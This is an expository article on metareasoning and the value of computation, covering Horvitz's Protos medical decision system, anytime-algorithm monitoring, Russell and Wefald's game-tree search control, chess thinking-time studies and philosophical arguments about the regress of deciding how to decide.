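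So we can tell little about how well an agent reasons from how long it delays. An agent with a speed of 0.2 and one with a speed of about 0.78 should both wait 2.35 minutes, but the first ends up with 63 and the second with 82. Unlike the best delay, the best amount of computing rises steadily with speed: measured as k multiplied by t, it is ln(8k). Doubling the speed from 0.5 to 1 shortens the best delay by a quarter but increases the amount of computing by half.

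The result for slow reasoners depends on the first guess being worth something. Horvitz and Breese also study a curve on which the value of the answer is 1 − 1/(k·t^a), with a positive constant a. On this curve, an answer after almost no computing is disastrously bad, so nobody should act at once. The best delay is (a/(kc))^(1/(a+1)), which grows without limit as the reasoner gets slower. Even with the best delay, a sufficiently slow reasoner gets a negative net value and should use another method if it has one. Horvitz suggests storing default rules in advance for emergencies. A stored rule may give a worse answer than a calculation would, but it is available almost immediately, which can make it the best choice if the patient's blood pressure suddenly collapses.

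### Jumps and unknown deadlines

Real algorithms often improve in jumps. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* notes that the quality stays the same until the algorithm finds a better solution, then rises all at once. V is then not concave, and comparing the marginal gain from computing with the marginal loss from waiting can mislead. Suppose the answer is worth 60 at first, 75 after two minutes and 100 after six, and each minute of waiting reduces the value by 5. The first minute of computing gains nothing and loses 5, so an agent that looks only one minute ahead stops immediately and gets 60. Stopping after two minutes gives 65, and stopping after six gives 70. An agent that knows when the jumps will happen only needs to compare acting at once with acting right after each jump.

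A similar problem arises if the harm from delay isn't convex. If the patient loses 20 during the first minute and nothing afterwards, the doctor should either act at once, which yields 60, or compute until more time would barely improve the answer, which yields nearly 80. Stopping after one minute would incur most of the harm and still give a poor answer.

Deadlines add a different difficulty, because the agent often doesn't know when they are. Suppose waiting does no gradual harm, but the patient may collapse at any moment, after which no treatment will help. If she is certain to collapse after exactly 20 minutes, the computer can run for nearly 20 minutes and reach a value of almost 100. Now suppose that she collapses at random at a constant rate of 5% a minute, so that she still has 20 minutes on average. The expected value of acting at time t is then the value of the answer multiplied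 by the chance that she hasn't yet collapsed:

e^(−0.05t) · (100 − 40e^(−kt))

At k = 0.5, the best delay is just under three minutes, compared with nearly 20 when the deadline is known, and the expected value is about 78. The halting condition changes only slightly. The doctor should stop when another minute of computing would add no more than 5% of the answer's current value, because 5% is what she risks losing by waiting. Horvitz's original analysis had the same structure, multiplying the value of the answer by a discount factor that fell from one towards zero as time passed.

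### Protos

In the late 1980s, Horvitz and his colleagues at Stanford built a system called Protos to test these ideas on medical decisions. Protos used belief networks, which are diagrams of the probabilistic links between diseases, bodily states and symptoms. Calculating a probability exactly in such a network is NP-hard, which means that every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size.

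Protos therefore used an anytime method called bounded conditioning, which splits the problem into simpler ones and solves the most informative first. After each one, it outputs an upper and a lower bound on the final probability, and the gap between them gradually narrows. Horvitz and colleagues tested the method on an intensive-care network with 37 nodes, which they divided into 144 smaller problems. Each took about 12 seconds, so solving all of them would have taken nearly half an hour. But the gap between the bounds halved roughly every 36 seconds, so after 72 seconds it was about a quarter of its original size.

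A doctor usually needs to know only whether the probability of respiratory failure is high enough to make treatment the better choice. Suppose needless treatment does 10 units of harm to the patient, and leaving respiratory failure untreated does 40. Treatment is then better if the probability of failure is above 0.2. If the doctor already knows that the probability is between 0.25 and 0.5, she will treat the patient whatever the exact figure is, so further computing has no value, as with the 90% test on a random number in the prime bet.

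If the bounds are 0.1 and 0.5, the better choice is still uncertain, but a mistake may matter little. Protos treated every value between the bounds as equally likely, which gives an average of 0.3, so the doctor would treat now. There is a one in four chance that the exact figure is below 0.2, which would make treatment a small mistake. Finishing the calculation instantly would be worth about 0.6, which Horvitz and colleagues call the expected value of perfect computation. If each minute of waiting reduces the value of the outcome by 1, even a 40-second calculation isn't worth the wait.

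In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, Horvitz and Rutledge (1991) measured the harm of delay in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death. They asked a decision maker to compare treatment at a given time with an imaginary cure that works instantly but has some probability of killing him. The higher the risk he would accept for the cure, the worse he considers treatment at that time. For example, if he would accept a 1% risk rather than have treatment now, and a 1.5% risk rather than have it in five minutes, he considers the delay as bad as a 5,000-micromort risk, or 1,000 micromorts a minute. Rutledge, who had expertise in emergency medicine, supplied the medical judgements.

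Protos worked in a loop. It estimated what a little more computing would gain after subtracting the cost of delay, computed further if the estimate was positive, and otherwise recommended an action. Horvitz and Rutledge report the results for two decisions, each at two levels of urgency:

| Decision | Urgency | Computing time | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ventilation therapy or minor treatment | Higher | 20 seconds | Minor treatment |
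| Same | Lower | 40 seconds | Minor treatment |
| Heart failure or low blood volume | Lower | 115 seconds | Treat for heart failure |
| Same, with much lower blood pressure | Higher | 30 seconds | Treat for heart failure |

The second decision is dangerous because low blood volume is treated with fluids and heart failure with a drug that removes fluid, and the wrong choice can kill the patient. At the lower level of urgency, the value of correctly treating heart failure decays as e^(−0.001t), with t in seconds, so it falls by about 11% in 115 seconds. In response to the drop in blood pressure, Protos raised the decay rate to 0.008, at which the same wait would have reduced the value by about 60%. It therefore stopped computing after 30 seconds, before the bounds had established which treatment was better.

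In some cases faster decay made Protos compute for longer, because decay also moves the threshold. In the example above, if delay reduces the benefit of treating respiratory failure from 40 to 30, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.25. A moving threshold can stay between the bounds as they narrow, so the bounds don't settle which treatment is better and further computing still looks worthwhile. Small changes in the assumed decay also sometimes changed the recommended treatment, which is a serious weakness in a system that relies on one physician's estimates of the harm from delay.

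These were demonstrations on a few simplified problems, not trials with patients, and some of the time pressure was artificial. Horvitz and Rutledge acknowledge that other algorithms, including exact ones, could already solve these networks faster than bounded conditioning could finish. They used the slower method because its gradual, predictable progress made the trade-off easier to study. A present-day computer solves a 37-node network exactly in well under a second, so for the decisions on which Horvitz and his colleagues tested Protos, k is now so large that the best delay is close to zero. Larger networks can still take too long to solve exactly.

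### Monitoring the computation

An agent can decide how long to compute before it starts, or it can watch the computation's progress and decide along the way when to stop. Hansen and Zilberstein call the first approach fixed allocation and the second monitoring. Fixed allocation works well if the algorithm's progress is predictable, but often it isn't.

To see how much monitoring can be worth, suppose the computer finds the complete answer all at once, at a random moment, with k again 0.5 a minute. Until then, the doctor has only her first guess. The probability that the answer has arrived by time t is 1 − e^(−kt), so the average value after t minutes is 100 − 40e^(−kt), as before. The best fixed allocation is still 2.77 minutes, worth 76.1. In three cases out of four, the answer arrives earlier and the patient waits needlessly for the rest of the 2.77 minutes. In the fourth, the doctor gives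 up although another minute of computing would add about 16 on average and the delay would subtract only 5.

A doctor who watches the screen does better. She acts as soon as the answer appears, which takes two minutes on average, so her expected net value is 100 − 5 × 2 = 90. The difference of about 14 is the value of the information she gets by watching. The two cases have the same average performance profile, so the average alone can't show whether monitoring is worthwhile.

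The simplest monitoring rule checks after each step whether one more step is worth the delay. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that this one-step rule is optimal if the check takes negligible time and a further step never becomes worthwhile again once it has stopped being worthwhile. The second condition holds, for example, if improvements get smaller on average as the answer gets better and each minute of delay does at least as much harm as the last. It fails if the answer barely improves at first and improves a lot later, and the rule then stops too early. Protos used a one-step rule, but further computing sometimes became worthwhile again after the system had estimated its value as zero or negative. In other cases the one-step estimate stayed positive for several steps while the patient's prospects steadily got worse. Horvitz and Rutledge responded by having the system look two or more steps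 ahead.

Hansen and Zilberstein solve the problem by working backwards from the last moment at which the algorithm could still be running, a technique called dynamic programming. Let U(q, t) be the utility of acting at time t on an answer of quality q, and W(q, t) the expected utility of continuing in the best way from there. Then

W(q, t) = max { U(q, t), Σ_q′ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) · W(q′, t + Δt) }

The first term is the value of stopping. The second averages over the qualities q′ that the answer might have after another step of length Δt. Solving this gives a table with "stop" or "continue" for every combination of quality and time. The number of operations grows with the number of time steps and the square of the number of quality levels, so 60 steps and 20 levels take only about 24,000. Engineers can compute the table before any patient arrives, so the computer then only has to look up the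 current entry.

Such a table is a policy, like the full list of plans for Savage's omelette, so choosing it early loses nothing. In the example, choosing a single halting time early loses about 14.

Checking can itself take time or effort, so Hansen and Zilberstein add a fixed penalty for each check and let the policy set the time of the next one. In the example where the answer arrives all at once, if the penalty is 1, the doctor should check about every 50 seconds and can expect a value of about 84.8. If the penalty is more than about 5.2, she does better to act after 2.77 minutes without checking.

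The proof that the table is optimal assumes that an algorithm's further progress depends only on the current quality of its answer, and that the agent can observe this quality. Both assumptions can fail. A computer planning a salesman's route can measure the length of its best route so far, but it doesn't have the length of the shortest possible route to compare it with. A route of length 260 is nearly perfect if the shortest is 250 and terrible if the shortest is 100. One workaround is to measure quality by bounds on the error, as Protos did.

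Hansen and Cohen (1992), in *Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines*, used dynamic programming to find the best rule for monitoring a task with a deadline before the general framework existed. They also showed that a program can learn this rule from experience without a model of how long the task takes. Carlin and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Monitoring of Distributed Anytime Algorithms*, extend monitoring to several agents that compute at the same time. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) describes Hansen and Zilberstein's method as a solution for "single-shot problems", in which the agent deliberates once and then acts. Collecting enough past runs for a performance profile also takes work, and the profile is of little use on a problem unlike the earlier ones. Some newer methods instead predict an algorithm's further progress from its progress so far on the current problem.

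## A chess move: which calculation to run next and when to stop

A chess player in a tournament has examined a few lines and thinks that a pawn move is her best option, though she isn't sure. She could play it and save time for later in the game. If she thinks further, she has to choose what to think about: the pawn move again, the bishop move that looks second best, or a move she hasn't considered yet. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, uses this player to introduce the problem of deciding which calculation to run next, in addition to when to stop. The doctor in intensive care only had to decide when to stop, because her computer ran one algorithm.

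Metareasoning is reasoning about which calculations to run and when to stop. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the decision-theoretic approach to 1968, when J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing calculations by how much they were expected to improve the decision. Good wanted to control a chess program's search this way. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) turned the idea into a method that a game-playing program could use.

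### Calculations as actions

Russell and Wefald treat a calculation as an action that takes time and can lead to a better move. At each moment the agent can play its default, the move that looks best so far, or run one of several calculations first. A calculation is useful only if it changes the agent's choice, as with a primality test in the prime bet.

Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, set the theory out step by step. The net value of a calculation S is the utility of running it minus the utility of playing the default at once. If the agent moves as soon as S ends, this comes to

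E[ max_i û_i ] − E[ û_d ] − TC(|S|)

Here E averages over the possible results of the calculation, û_i is the estimated value of move i after the calculation, d is the default move, |S| is the length of the calculation, and TC is the loss from taking that much time. Statistics on past calculations can supply the probabilities of the results, just as past runs supply a performance profile.

Under the control rule, the agent keeps running the calculation with the highest net value until none has a positive net value, then plays the move that looks best. This extends the doctor's halting condition to an agent with several calculations to choose from.

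The formula is usable only because it simplifies a good deal:

- The time cost depends on how long the calculation takes, not on which move the agent ends up playing.
- The agent compares single calculations, not sequences of them.
- It values each calculation as if it had to move immediately afterwards. Russell and Wefald call this the single-step assumption.
- In the game-playing version, each calculation changes the estimate of only one move.

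Without the second and third simplifications, the agent would have to average over every sequence of further calculations that might follow S, and over the moves they lead to. The sequences can be arbitrarily long, so no practical program can do this.

With all four in place, the benefit takes a simple form. Let m be the value of the default. Examining a rival move pays off only if the rival's new estimate x is above m, so the expected benefit is

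∫_m^∞ p(x) · (x − m) dx

where p(x) is the probability density of the new estimate. Re-examining the default pays off only if its estimate falls below that of the runner-up.

Suppose move A looks worth 10, B 9 and C 6. Each calculation takes time worth 0.5 and has two equally likely results.

| Calculation | Possible new estimates | Change of move | Expected benefit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
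| Re-examine A | 13 or 7 | To B, if A falls to 7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Examine B | 9.5 or 8.5 | None | 0 | −0.5 |
| Examine C | 14 or −2 | To C, if C rises to 14 | 2 | 1.5 |

The agent should start by examining C, although C looks like the worst move. If C turns out to be worth 14, the agent plays it, because A can't be worth more than 13. If C drops to −2, re-examining A is still worthwhile. The agent averages 11.75 after a deduction for its calculations, compared with 10 for playing A at once. Examining B is pointless, even though B is the closest rival, because the result can't change the choice.

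### Othello

A game-playing program looks ahead by building a tree of moves and replies. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. Most of these positions don't affect the choice of move. Suppose move A is worth 10, and move B is worth only 6 because the opponent has a strong reply to it. The opponent's next-best reply would hold B to 7, so B can't rise above 7 even if the strong reply turns out to be a blunder. Re-examining the strong reply therefore can't change the choice, and the program can skip it. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, derives tests of this kind from the value of computation.

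Russell tested the resulting program at Othello against alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips branches that cannot affect the result. Both programs used the same scoring function. Against a search two moves deep, each side won eight games, and Russell's program examined 9,280 positions to its opponent's 44,866. Against a search six moves deep, Russell's program won six games out of eight and examined about 76,000 positions, while its opponent examined about 4.6 million, roughly 60 times as many.

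Eight games are too few to show which program is stronger, since if the two were equal, a given side would still score 6–2 or better about 14% of the time. The reduction in positions searched is too large to be luck. But the count of positions leaves out the time the program spends estimating which calculation is worth running, which a full comparison would have to include.

### Where the one-step rule fails

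Russell and Wefald's paper reporting their first success at Othello also showed that the single-step assumption is "untenable in general". A small example shows why. Move A is worth 10. Move B looks worth 6, but its value has two unknown components, each equally likely to add or subtract 3. The agent can calculate either component, but each calculation subtracts c from the value it ends up with.

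One calculation raises B's estimated value to 9 or lowers it to 3. A is still better either way, so the calculation never changes the choice and the one-step rule leads to playing A immediately. But a quarter of the time both components are favourable and B is worth 12, which is 2 more than A. Knowing both components is therefore worth 0.5.

The agent doesn't have to commit to both calculations. If the first result is bad, B can't be worth more than 6 and the agent should stop. It needs the second calculation only half the time, so it runs 1.5 calculations on average, and the value of starting is

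0.5 − 1.5c

This is positive if c is below one third. An agent that had to commit to both calculations at once would get 0.5 − 2c, which is positive only if c is below one quarter. So when c is between one quarter and one third, deliberating is worthwhile only if the agent can stop after the first calculation.

Once the first component has turned out well, the one-step rule works again. B then stands at 9, another calculation has an even chance of raising it to 12, and the expected benefit is 1. Someone following the rule would therefore finish the analysis from this point, but would not have started it.

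Hay and colleagues prove that an agent following the rule may stop too early but never too late, because whenever the rule calls for another calculation, the best policy also continues. As with the doctor's one-step monitoring rule, stopping is right if the rule would stop now and in every situation that further calculation could lead to. The example doesn't meet this condition, because the rule would continue if B rose to 9.

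Dividing thought into smaller steps makes the failure worse. A player may need a dozen small observations to change their mind about a move, none of them enough by itself. The Othello program in Russell's paper partly avoids this by estimating the benefit of examining several replies together and dividing by their number. In the example, the estimated benefit of the pair is 0.25 per calculation, so the program would start whenever c is below one quarter. It would still miss the cases where c is between a quarter and a third, because its estimate leaves out the option of stopping halfway.

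Hay and colleagues propose a better approximation, the "blinkered" policy. For each move, it works out the best plan for running any number of calculations about that move alone, including when to stop, and then starts on the most promising plan. It handles the example correctly because both unknown components belong to B. It can still go wrong when the agent needs to combine calculations about different moves. In a simulated choice among 25 options, the blinkered policy clearly did better than the one-step rule and the other methods tested. As the penalty for each calculation fell, the one-step rule stopped improving because it soon reached a point where no single calculation could change its choice.

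The average number of calculations under the best policy also can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by c. In the example, this limit is 0.5/c, which is 1.5 when c is one third, the point at which deliberation stops being worth starting.

The limit applies only to the average. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the uncertain option, but each run lowers its utility by 0.005. It should continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. This takes 3.6 runs on average, but each pair of runs has a 4 in 9 chance of producing one success and one failure, which leaves the agent where it started. (Hay and colleagues, who devised the example, give this chance as one third, but the two possible orders have a combined probability of 4/9.) About once in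 1,500 times, the agent is still undecided after 18 runs. It has then lost 0.09, more than the 0.083 it would have gained from knowing the true success rate at the outset. It should still continue, because stopping would not recover that loss.

In some problems, the maximum number of simulations is also finite. If one option has a known success rate of 0.5, the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each simulation subtracts c from the payoff, the best policy never runs more than 0.25/c − 3 simulations, which is 22 when c is 0.01.

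### Simulations and slot machines

Choosing which move to simulate resembles a bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose which of several slot machines to play next without knowing their average payouts. From 2006, Go programs used a method called UCT, which treats the choice of simulations as a series of bandit problems. Roughly, it scores each move by its results so far, adds a bonus for moves it has rarely tried, and simulates the move with the highest total.

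Hay and colleagues argue that the two problems differ because a gambler loses real money by trying a bad machine, whereas simulating a blunder takes no more computation than simulating a good move. Bandit methods avoid machines that look bad in order to limit the gambler's losses. When applied to chess, they therefore examine unpromising moves too rarely, even though a calculation about an apparently bad move can be the most useful one available, as with C in the table above. They also have no stopping rule, because their designers assumed that the gambler would play for ever.

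A theorem about bandits also doesn't carry over to calculations. John Gittins proved that, in a standard class of bandit problems, the gambler does best by giving each machine a score that depends only on that machine's record and always playing the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues use a choice among three options to show that calculations can't have such scores. The first option is worth 1.5 or −1.5, and the second 1.75 or 0.25, with equal chances in each case. The third has a known value. Learning the true value of either uncertain option subtracts 0.2 from the final payoff.

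| Value of the third option | Net gain from checking the first option first | Net gain from checking the second option first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The value of the third option determines which calculation the agent should run first, even though neither calculation gives any information about that option. If the third option is worth 0, the agent would choose the second option without thinking, and checking only the second option wouldn't change that choice. If the third option is worth 1, the agent has a good fallback if the second turns out to be bad, so checking the second becomes more useful.

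To test their approach, Hay and colleagues modified Pachi, a strong Go program of the time. Their version chose which available move to simulate next by estimating the value of information, and used UCT further down the tree. It stopped when another simulation was worth too little, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a 9×9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the UCT version. The advantage was smaller with many fewer simulations, when stopping early led to poor moves, and with many more, when the saved simulations added little. The experiment changed both the choice of simulations and the stopping rule, so we can't tell from the 64% how much each contributed.

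### Thinking now or later in the game

The Go program treated each available move as if it had a fixed value that simulations gradually reveal. Sezener objects that the value of a move in a long game also depends on how well the player will think later. A player who is short of time may sensibly avoid a complicated position that she would welcome if she had an hour left.

Sezener defines a move's value for two extreme cases. The static value is the move's value if the agent will do no further calculation, and the dynamic value is its value if the agent can do an unlimited amount. The value of a calculation is the expected increase in the value of the best move, under whichever definition applies.

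Suppose a quiet move is worth 1. A sharp move leads to a position with two continuations, each independently worth 4 or −4 with equal probability. A player who can't calculate any further must pick a continuation blindly, so the static value of the sharp move is 0 and she should play the quiet one. If she can analyse both continuations when she gets there, at least one will be worth 4 three times out of four. The dynamic value of the sharp move is therefore 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2, and she should play it.

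Suppose she analyses one continuation before she moves. If it is worth 4, she plays the sharp move. If it is worth −4, she prefers the quiet move, because the other continuation is worth 0 on average. Her expected value is 2.5. The analysis therefore adds 1.5 to the static starting point of 1, but only 0.5 to the dynamic starting point of 2. Thinking now is less valuable to someone who will have time to think later, so an agent that ignores its future calculations can deliberate too much before its first move.

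Most real players have a limited amount of time left, which puts them somewhere between the two extremes, so neither definition describes them exactly. Sezener nevertheless built search algorithms on these values, and they did about as well as the best alternative or better in peg solitaire and in an artificial family of decision trees.

### How people use the chess clock

Researchers can use online chess to test whether people think longer when thinking is worth more. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed 519 million moves from about 12.5 million games on the website Lichess. They left out the openings, which players often memorise, and the late stages of very long games.

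To estimate the benefit of thinking in a position, the researchers used the chess program Stockfish. A search one move deep represented a player's first impression, and a search fifteen moves deep represented careful thought. If both searches picked the same move, the benefit was zero. Otherwise, it was the difference between the two moves' probabilities of winning, as estimated by the deep search.

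Under all eleven time limits, players thought longer in positions where the benefit was higher. In games with one minute per player, the average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds as the benefit went from 0 to 40 percentage points. In ten-minute games, it rose by about 6.7 seconds over the same range. Both increases are about 1.1% of the starting clock. For individual players within a game, the correlation between benefit and thinking time was modest, roughly 0.1 to 0.2, and higher for stronger players.

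A player can't know the benefit of thinking before she has thought. Russek and colleagues therefore also estimated an expected benefit, by treating the value of each move after calculation as uncertain. Among positions where the deep search only confirmed the first impression, players still thought longer when the expected benefit was high. This fits the theory well, since a calculation can be worth running even if it changes nothing. But the estimate overstates what the player could have known, because Russek and colleagues based the amount of uncertainty on how much the deep search had actually revised each move's value.

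*Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) finds that strong Lichess players in fast games thought longest, on average, when the gap between the leading moves was about a tenth of a pawn. This is another pattern the theory would predict. If two moves are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the player chooses, and if one is far better, she usually sees it quickly.

Each second also matters more as the clock runs down. In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), players spent about six seconds longer on a move for each additional minute they had left. Russek and colleagues measured how much losing time hurts players in online chess, and a simple model based on that measurement reproduced the general pattern of thinking times.

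Players could show these patterns without estimating the value of a calculation. A player who thinks until one move looks clearly better would also take longer over difficult positions. Russek and colleagues accept this, and claim only that the players' behaviour approximates the result of weighing the benefits of further thought against its drawbacks. Players could also think longer when the benefit is greater and still think too long, or too little, on average.

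### Learning when to think

A program can learn from experience which calculations are worth running, instead of working out their value from a formula. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) tested this on three kinds of problem: when to stop calculating, which of several actions to investigate, and how to plan a sequence of actions. The learned method performed near-optimally on all three and significantly better than the one-step rule. The blinkered policy matched it at investigating separate actions, but even a generalised version did worse at planning, where one calculation can change the value of many plans.

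In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) study an agent that must repeatedly choose between reacting and planning on its way to a goal. Its quick reactions come from four neural networks trained to imitate a planner on half of the tasks, and they often do badly on the other half. Planning works on all of the tasks but takes longer, because each action takes one unit of time and computing each step of a plan adds half a unit. A separate controller learns by trial and error when to react and when to make a short, medium or long plan, based on how uncertain the four networks are, how far away the goal is, and what it chose recently.

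The table gives the average time cost per attempt, including planning, so lower is better.

| Task | Learned controller | Always react | Best fixed plan length | Reactions as a share of the controller's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 (medium) | 44% |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 (medium) | 24% |
| Moving a robot arm around obstacles | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 (long) | 77% |
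| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 (long) | 51% |
| Steering around obstacles | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 (short) | 20% |

The controller beat every fixed strategy on all five tasks, though only narrowly on two. Much of its success depends on the uncertainty signal, which indicates when its reactions are unreliable. Without that signal, the average cost rose from 24.1 to 36.8. Without the record of recent observations, which probably helps the controller detect when it is stuck, the average cost rose even further, to 43.5.

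In a further experiment on three of the tasks, the networks kept learning by imitating the plans that the controller requested. As they improved, the controller planned less and less, until it relied entirely on reactions. Besides improving the present decision, a calculation can therefore make later calculations unnecessary, a benefit that Russell and Wefald's formula leaves out.

The tests favored planning because the planner had a perfect model of the world and nothing in that world moved while it was computing. Labiosa and Hanna conclude that the controller learned when to plan but not how long to plan, because the mix of short and long plans barely changed when they increased the penalty for planning. But the penalty per planned step was the same whatever the length of the plan, so increasing it gave the controller little reason to prefer shorter plans. A real search usually needs much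 more computation per step as it looks further ahead.

Labiosa and Hanna see the same trade-off in language models, which can answer a question directly or write out a long chain of reasoning first. They cite several 2025 papers on when a model should reason first, including work by Paglieri and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues. These methods build the decision into the language model itself, which Labiosa and Hanna consider less adaptable than a separate controller. Ong and colleagues (2025) use a separate controller to send each question to a larger or smaller model, but it learns from a fixed set of human preferences, not from the results of its own choices.

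The failure of the one-step rule matters in practice for language models, which write their reasoning in tokens (words or fragments of words). One more token hardly ever changes the answer, so a rule that valued each token separately would make the model answer at once, even when a page of reasoning would have corrected a mistake. A workable rule has to value longer stretches of reasoning and let the model stop partway through them, as in the example with two unknown components.

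## Plans for an evening: the cost of deciding how long to deliberate

In *Decision Theory and the Rationality of Further Deliberation* (2002), the philosopher Igor Douven discusses someone who has a free evening but has not thought of a plan that appeals to her. It is one o'clock, so she has all afternoon to think of others. Standard decision theory ranks the plans on her list, but it doesn't determine whether she should stop adding to it. If she settles for the least dreary plan now, she maximises expected utility over the options she has considered, yet most people would say she gave up too early, though nobody would object if she made the same choice from the same list at five to eight.

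The chess player's calculations showed her how good her available moves were, but deliberating about plans for an evening can also produce new options. An ideal agent doesn't need to search for options because it starts with the full list. Douven argues that a theory of rational choice should take account of the circumstances in which an agent stops deliberating, and that such a theory can still be recognisably Bayesian because it relies on credences and expected utilities.

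### The value of looking for more options

A simple way to do this is to treat further thought as an option with its own expected utility. Suppose the best plan so far is worth 20. Each half-hour of thought takes effort worth 2 and produces one new plan, whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If her best plan is worth m, another half-hour raises that value on average by

(100 − m)² / 200

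This is more than 2 until m reaches 80, so she should keep thinking until she has a plan worth at least 80 or runs out of time. If she has time for eight new plans, she can expect about 78.5 after subtracting the effort. The value of delay is therefore about 58.5.

She can't inspect plans that she hasn't thought of yet, so she has to estimate from experience how often new ones come to her and how good they tend to be. Whether she should keep thinking is sensitive to this estimate. If only one half-hour in ten produces a new plan, another half-hour of thinking is worth 3.2 on average and she should still continue. If only one in twenty does, it is worth 1.6 and she should settle for her best plan now.

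At one o'clock she can adopt the policy "do the best thing I have thought of by six" and lose nothing, but she still has to spend the afternoon looking. If she instead accepts a dinner invitation at one o'clock and can't cancel, she gives up the chance to find a better plan and choose it.

### Is it ever rational to calculate?

Treating thought as an option that uses up resources leads to a puzzle. Schwarz's *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?* gives an argument that seems to show that calculating them is never rational.

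Suppose the choice is between an open-air concert, which is better in dry weather, and a film, which is better in the rain. A third option is to calculate the expected utilities of the other two and then take the better one. Let p be the probability that the calculation favours the concert, and c the cost of calculating. Schwarz assumes that the result of the calculation is independent of the weather. Then

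EU(calculate) = p · EU(concert) + (1 − p) · EU(film) − c

A weighted average can't be larger than the larger of its two terms. So if calculating lowers utility by any amount, at least one of the two direct choices, going straight to the concert or straight to the film, has a higher expected utility than calculating first.

The results of many useful calculations aren't independent of what the agent is uncertain about. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) describes an agent that can take either $100 or an amount given by a complicated formula, for example $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. If the agent's credence in "prime" is one half, both options are worth $100. Finding out whether the number is prime before choosing would resolve the agent's uncertainty, so it would get $200 half the time and $100 otherwise, which makes the calculation worth up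 to $50.

Schwarz considers such exceptions highly unusual, since the calculation he has in mind only combines probabilities and utilities the agent already has. A primality test changes the probabilities. Lipman's example therefore shows that the argument doesn't cover all deliberation, but it doesn't refute it for Schwarz's own case.

That case has a different problem, which is that the argument gives her a reason not to calculate only if she already knows the expected utility of each option. She would be calculating to find that out. Suppose she has a probability and a utility for each of forty things that might happen at the concert, but hasn't worked out the expected utility. She thinks it is equally likely to be 70 or 50. The film is worth 60, and doing the calculation would lower her utility by 2. Either direct choice looks worth 60, while calculating and then choosing the better option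 looks worth 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 60 − 2 = 63. Schwarz's formula is still correct. If the concert's expected utility is 70, going straight there is worth 70, compared with 68 if she calculates first. If it is 50, going straight to the film is worth 60, compared with 58. One of the direct options is always better than calculating, but she doesn't know which.

Schwarz offers a similar diagnosis. A coherent agent is logically omniscient, so if it knows its own probabilities and utilities, it already knows the total and shouldn't give up anything to calculate it. An agent that doesn't know the total is incoherent, and Schwarz doubts that maximising expected utility is still the right standard for such an agent. The calculation that gave 63 relies on that standard. Halpern and Pass also rely on it in their model, and logical induction supports an agent's credences only in the long run, so neither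 fully answers his doubt.

Schwarz also considers the reply that calculating competes only with other ways of reaching a decision, such as trusting one's instincts. He isn't convinced, because going left, going right and sitting down to calculate all seem to be genuine options for someone at a fork in the road. And if an agent must choose how to decide before it can choose an act, it presumably also needs a way to choose how to decide.

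### The regress

Savage asked for a theory that takes account of the effort of thinking, and wondered whether it would "entail paradox". The regress is the main reason to fear that it would. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad 2022) describes the regress as a series of ever larger decision problems. In the evening example, the smallest problem contains only the plans themselves. The next adds ways of choosing a plan, such as thinking until six or asking a friend, and the third adds ways of choosing between those, such as recalling which of them worked last time. Each addition takes time, so each seems to require another decision about whether it is worthwhile. Stopping at any particular point also seems arbitrary. Lipman asks why an agent that chooses its actions imperfectly, because choosing well is costly, should be any better at choosing its decision procedures.

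The higher levels often matter very little. In the intensive care example, with a computing speed of 0.5, a doctor who guesses that she should stop after two minutes does less than 0.9 worse than one who stops at the best time. The patient loses that much in about ten seconds of waiting, so working out the exact time is hardly worthwhile. Thorstad argues more generally that each further level takes much more thinking than the last and soon adds little. But the doctor can rely on this only if she has reason to believe her guess is roughly right.

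Lipman doesn't look for a highest level. He asks whether a complete description of the agent's problem exists, one that includes every way the agent could reduce its uncertainty as an option, and also covers its uncertainty about each of those options. Let U(O) be the agent's uncertainty about a set of options O, and let D(U(O)) be the original acts together with every procedure for investigating that uncertainty before acting. A complete description is a fixed point, a set for which

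O = D(U(O))

To find one, Lipman starts with the acts and adds the ways of investigating them. The agent may be unsure how costly or reliable these are, so he adds ways of investigating that too, and keeps repeating this step. Even infinitely many rounds may not be enough, because a procedure that investigates something from round 1, then something from round 2, and so on without end doesn't belong to any single round. Lipman therefore adds such procedures and continues, numbering the further rounds with set theory's transfinite numbers, which are used to count beyond the infinite. He proves that this eventually produces a set that needs no more additions, provided that no single calculation draws on too many rounds at once.

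The theorist uses these rounds to show that the complete set exists, but the agent doesn't go through them. It just takes whichever option in the set seems best, which may be to act immediately. An agent can therefore have limited rationality and still choose its decision procedure optimally by its own judgment.

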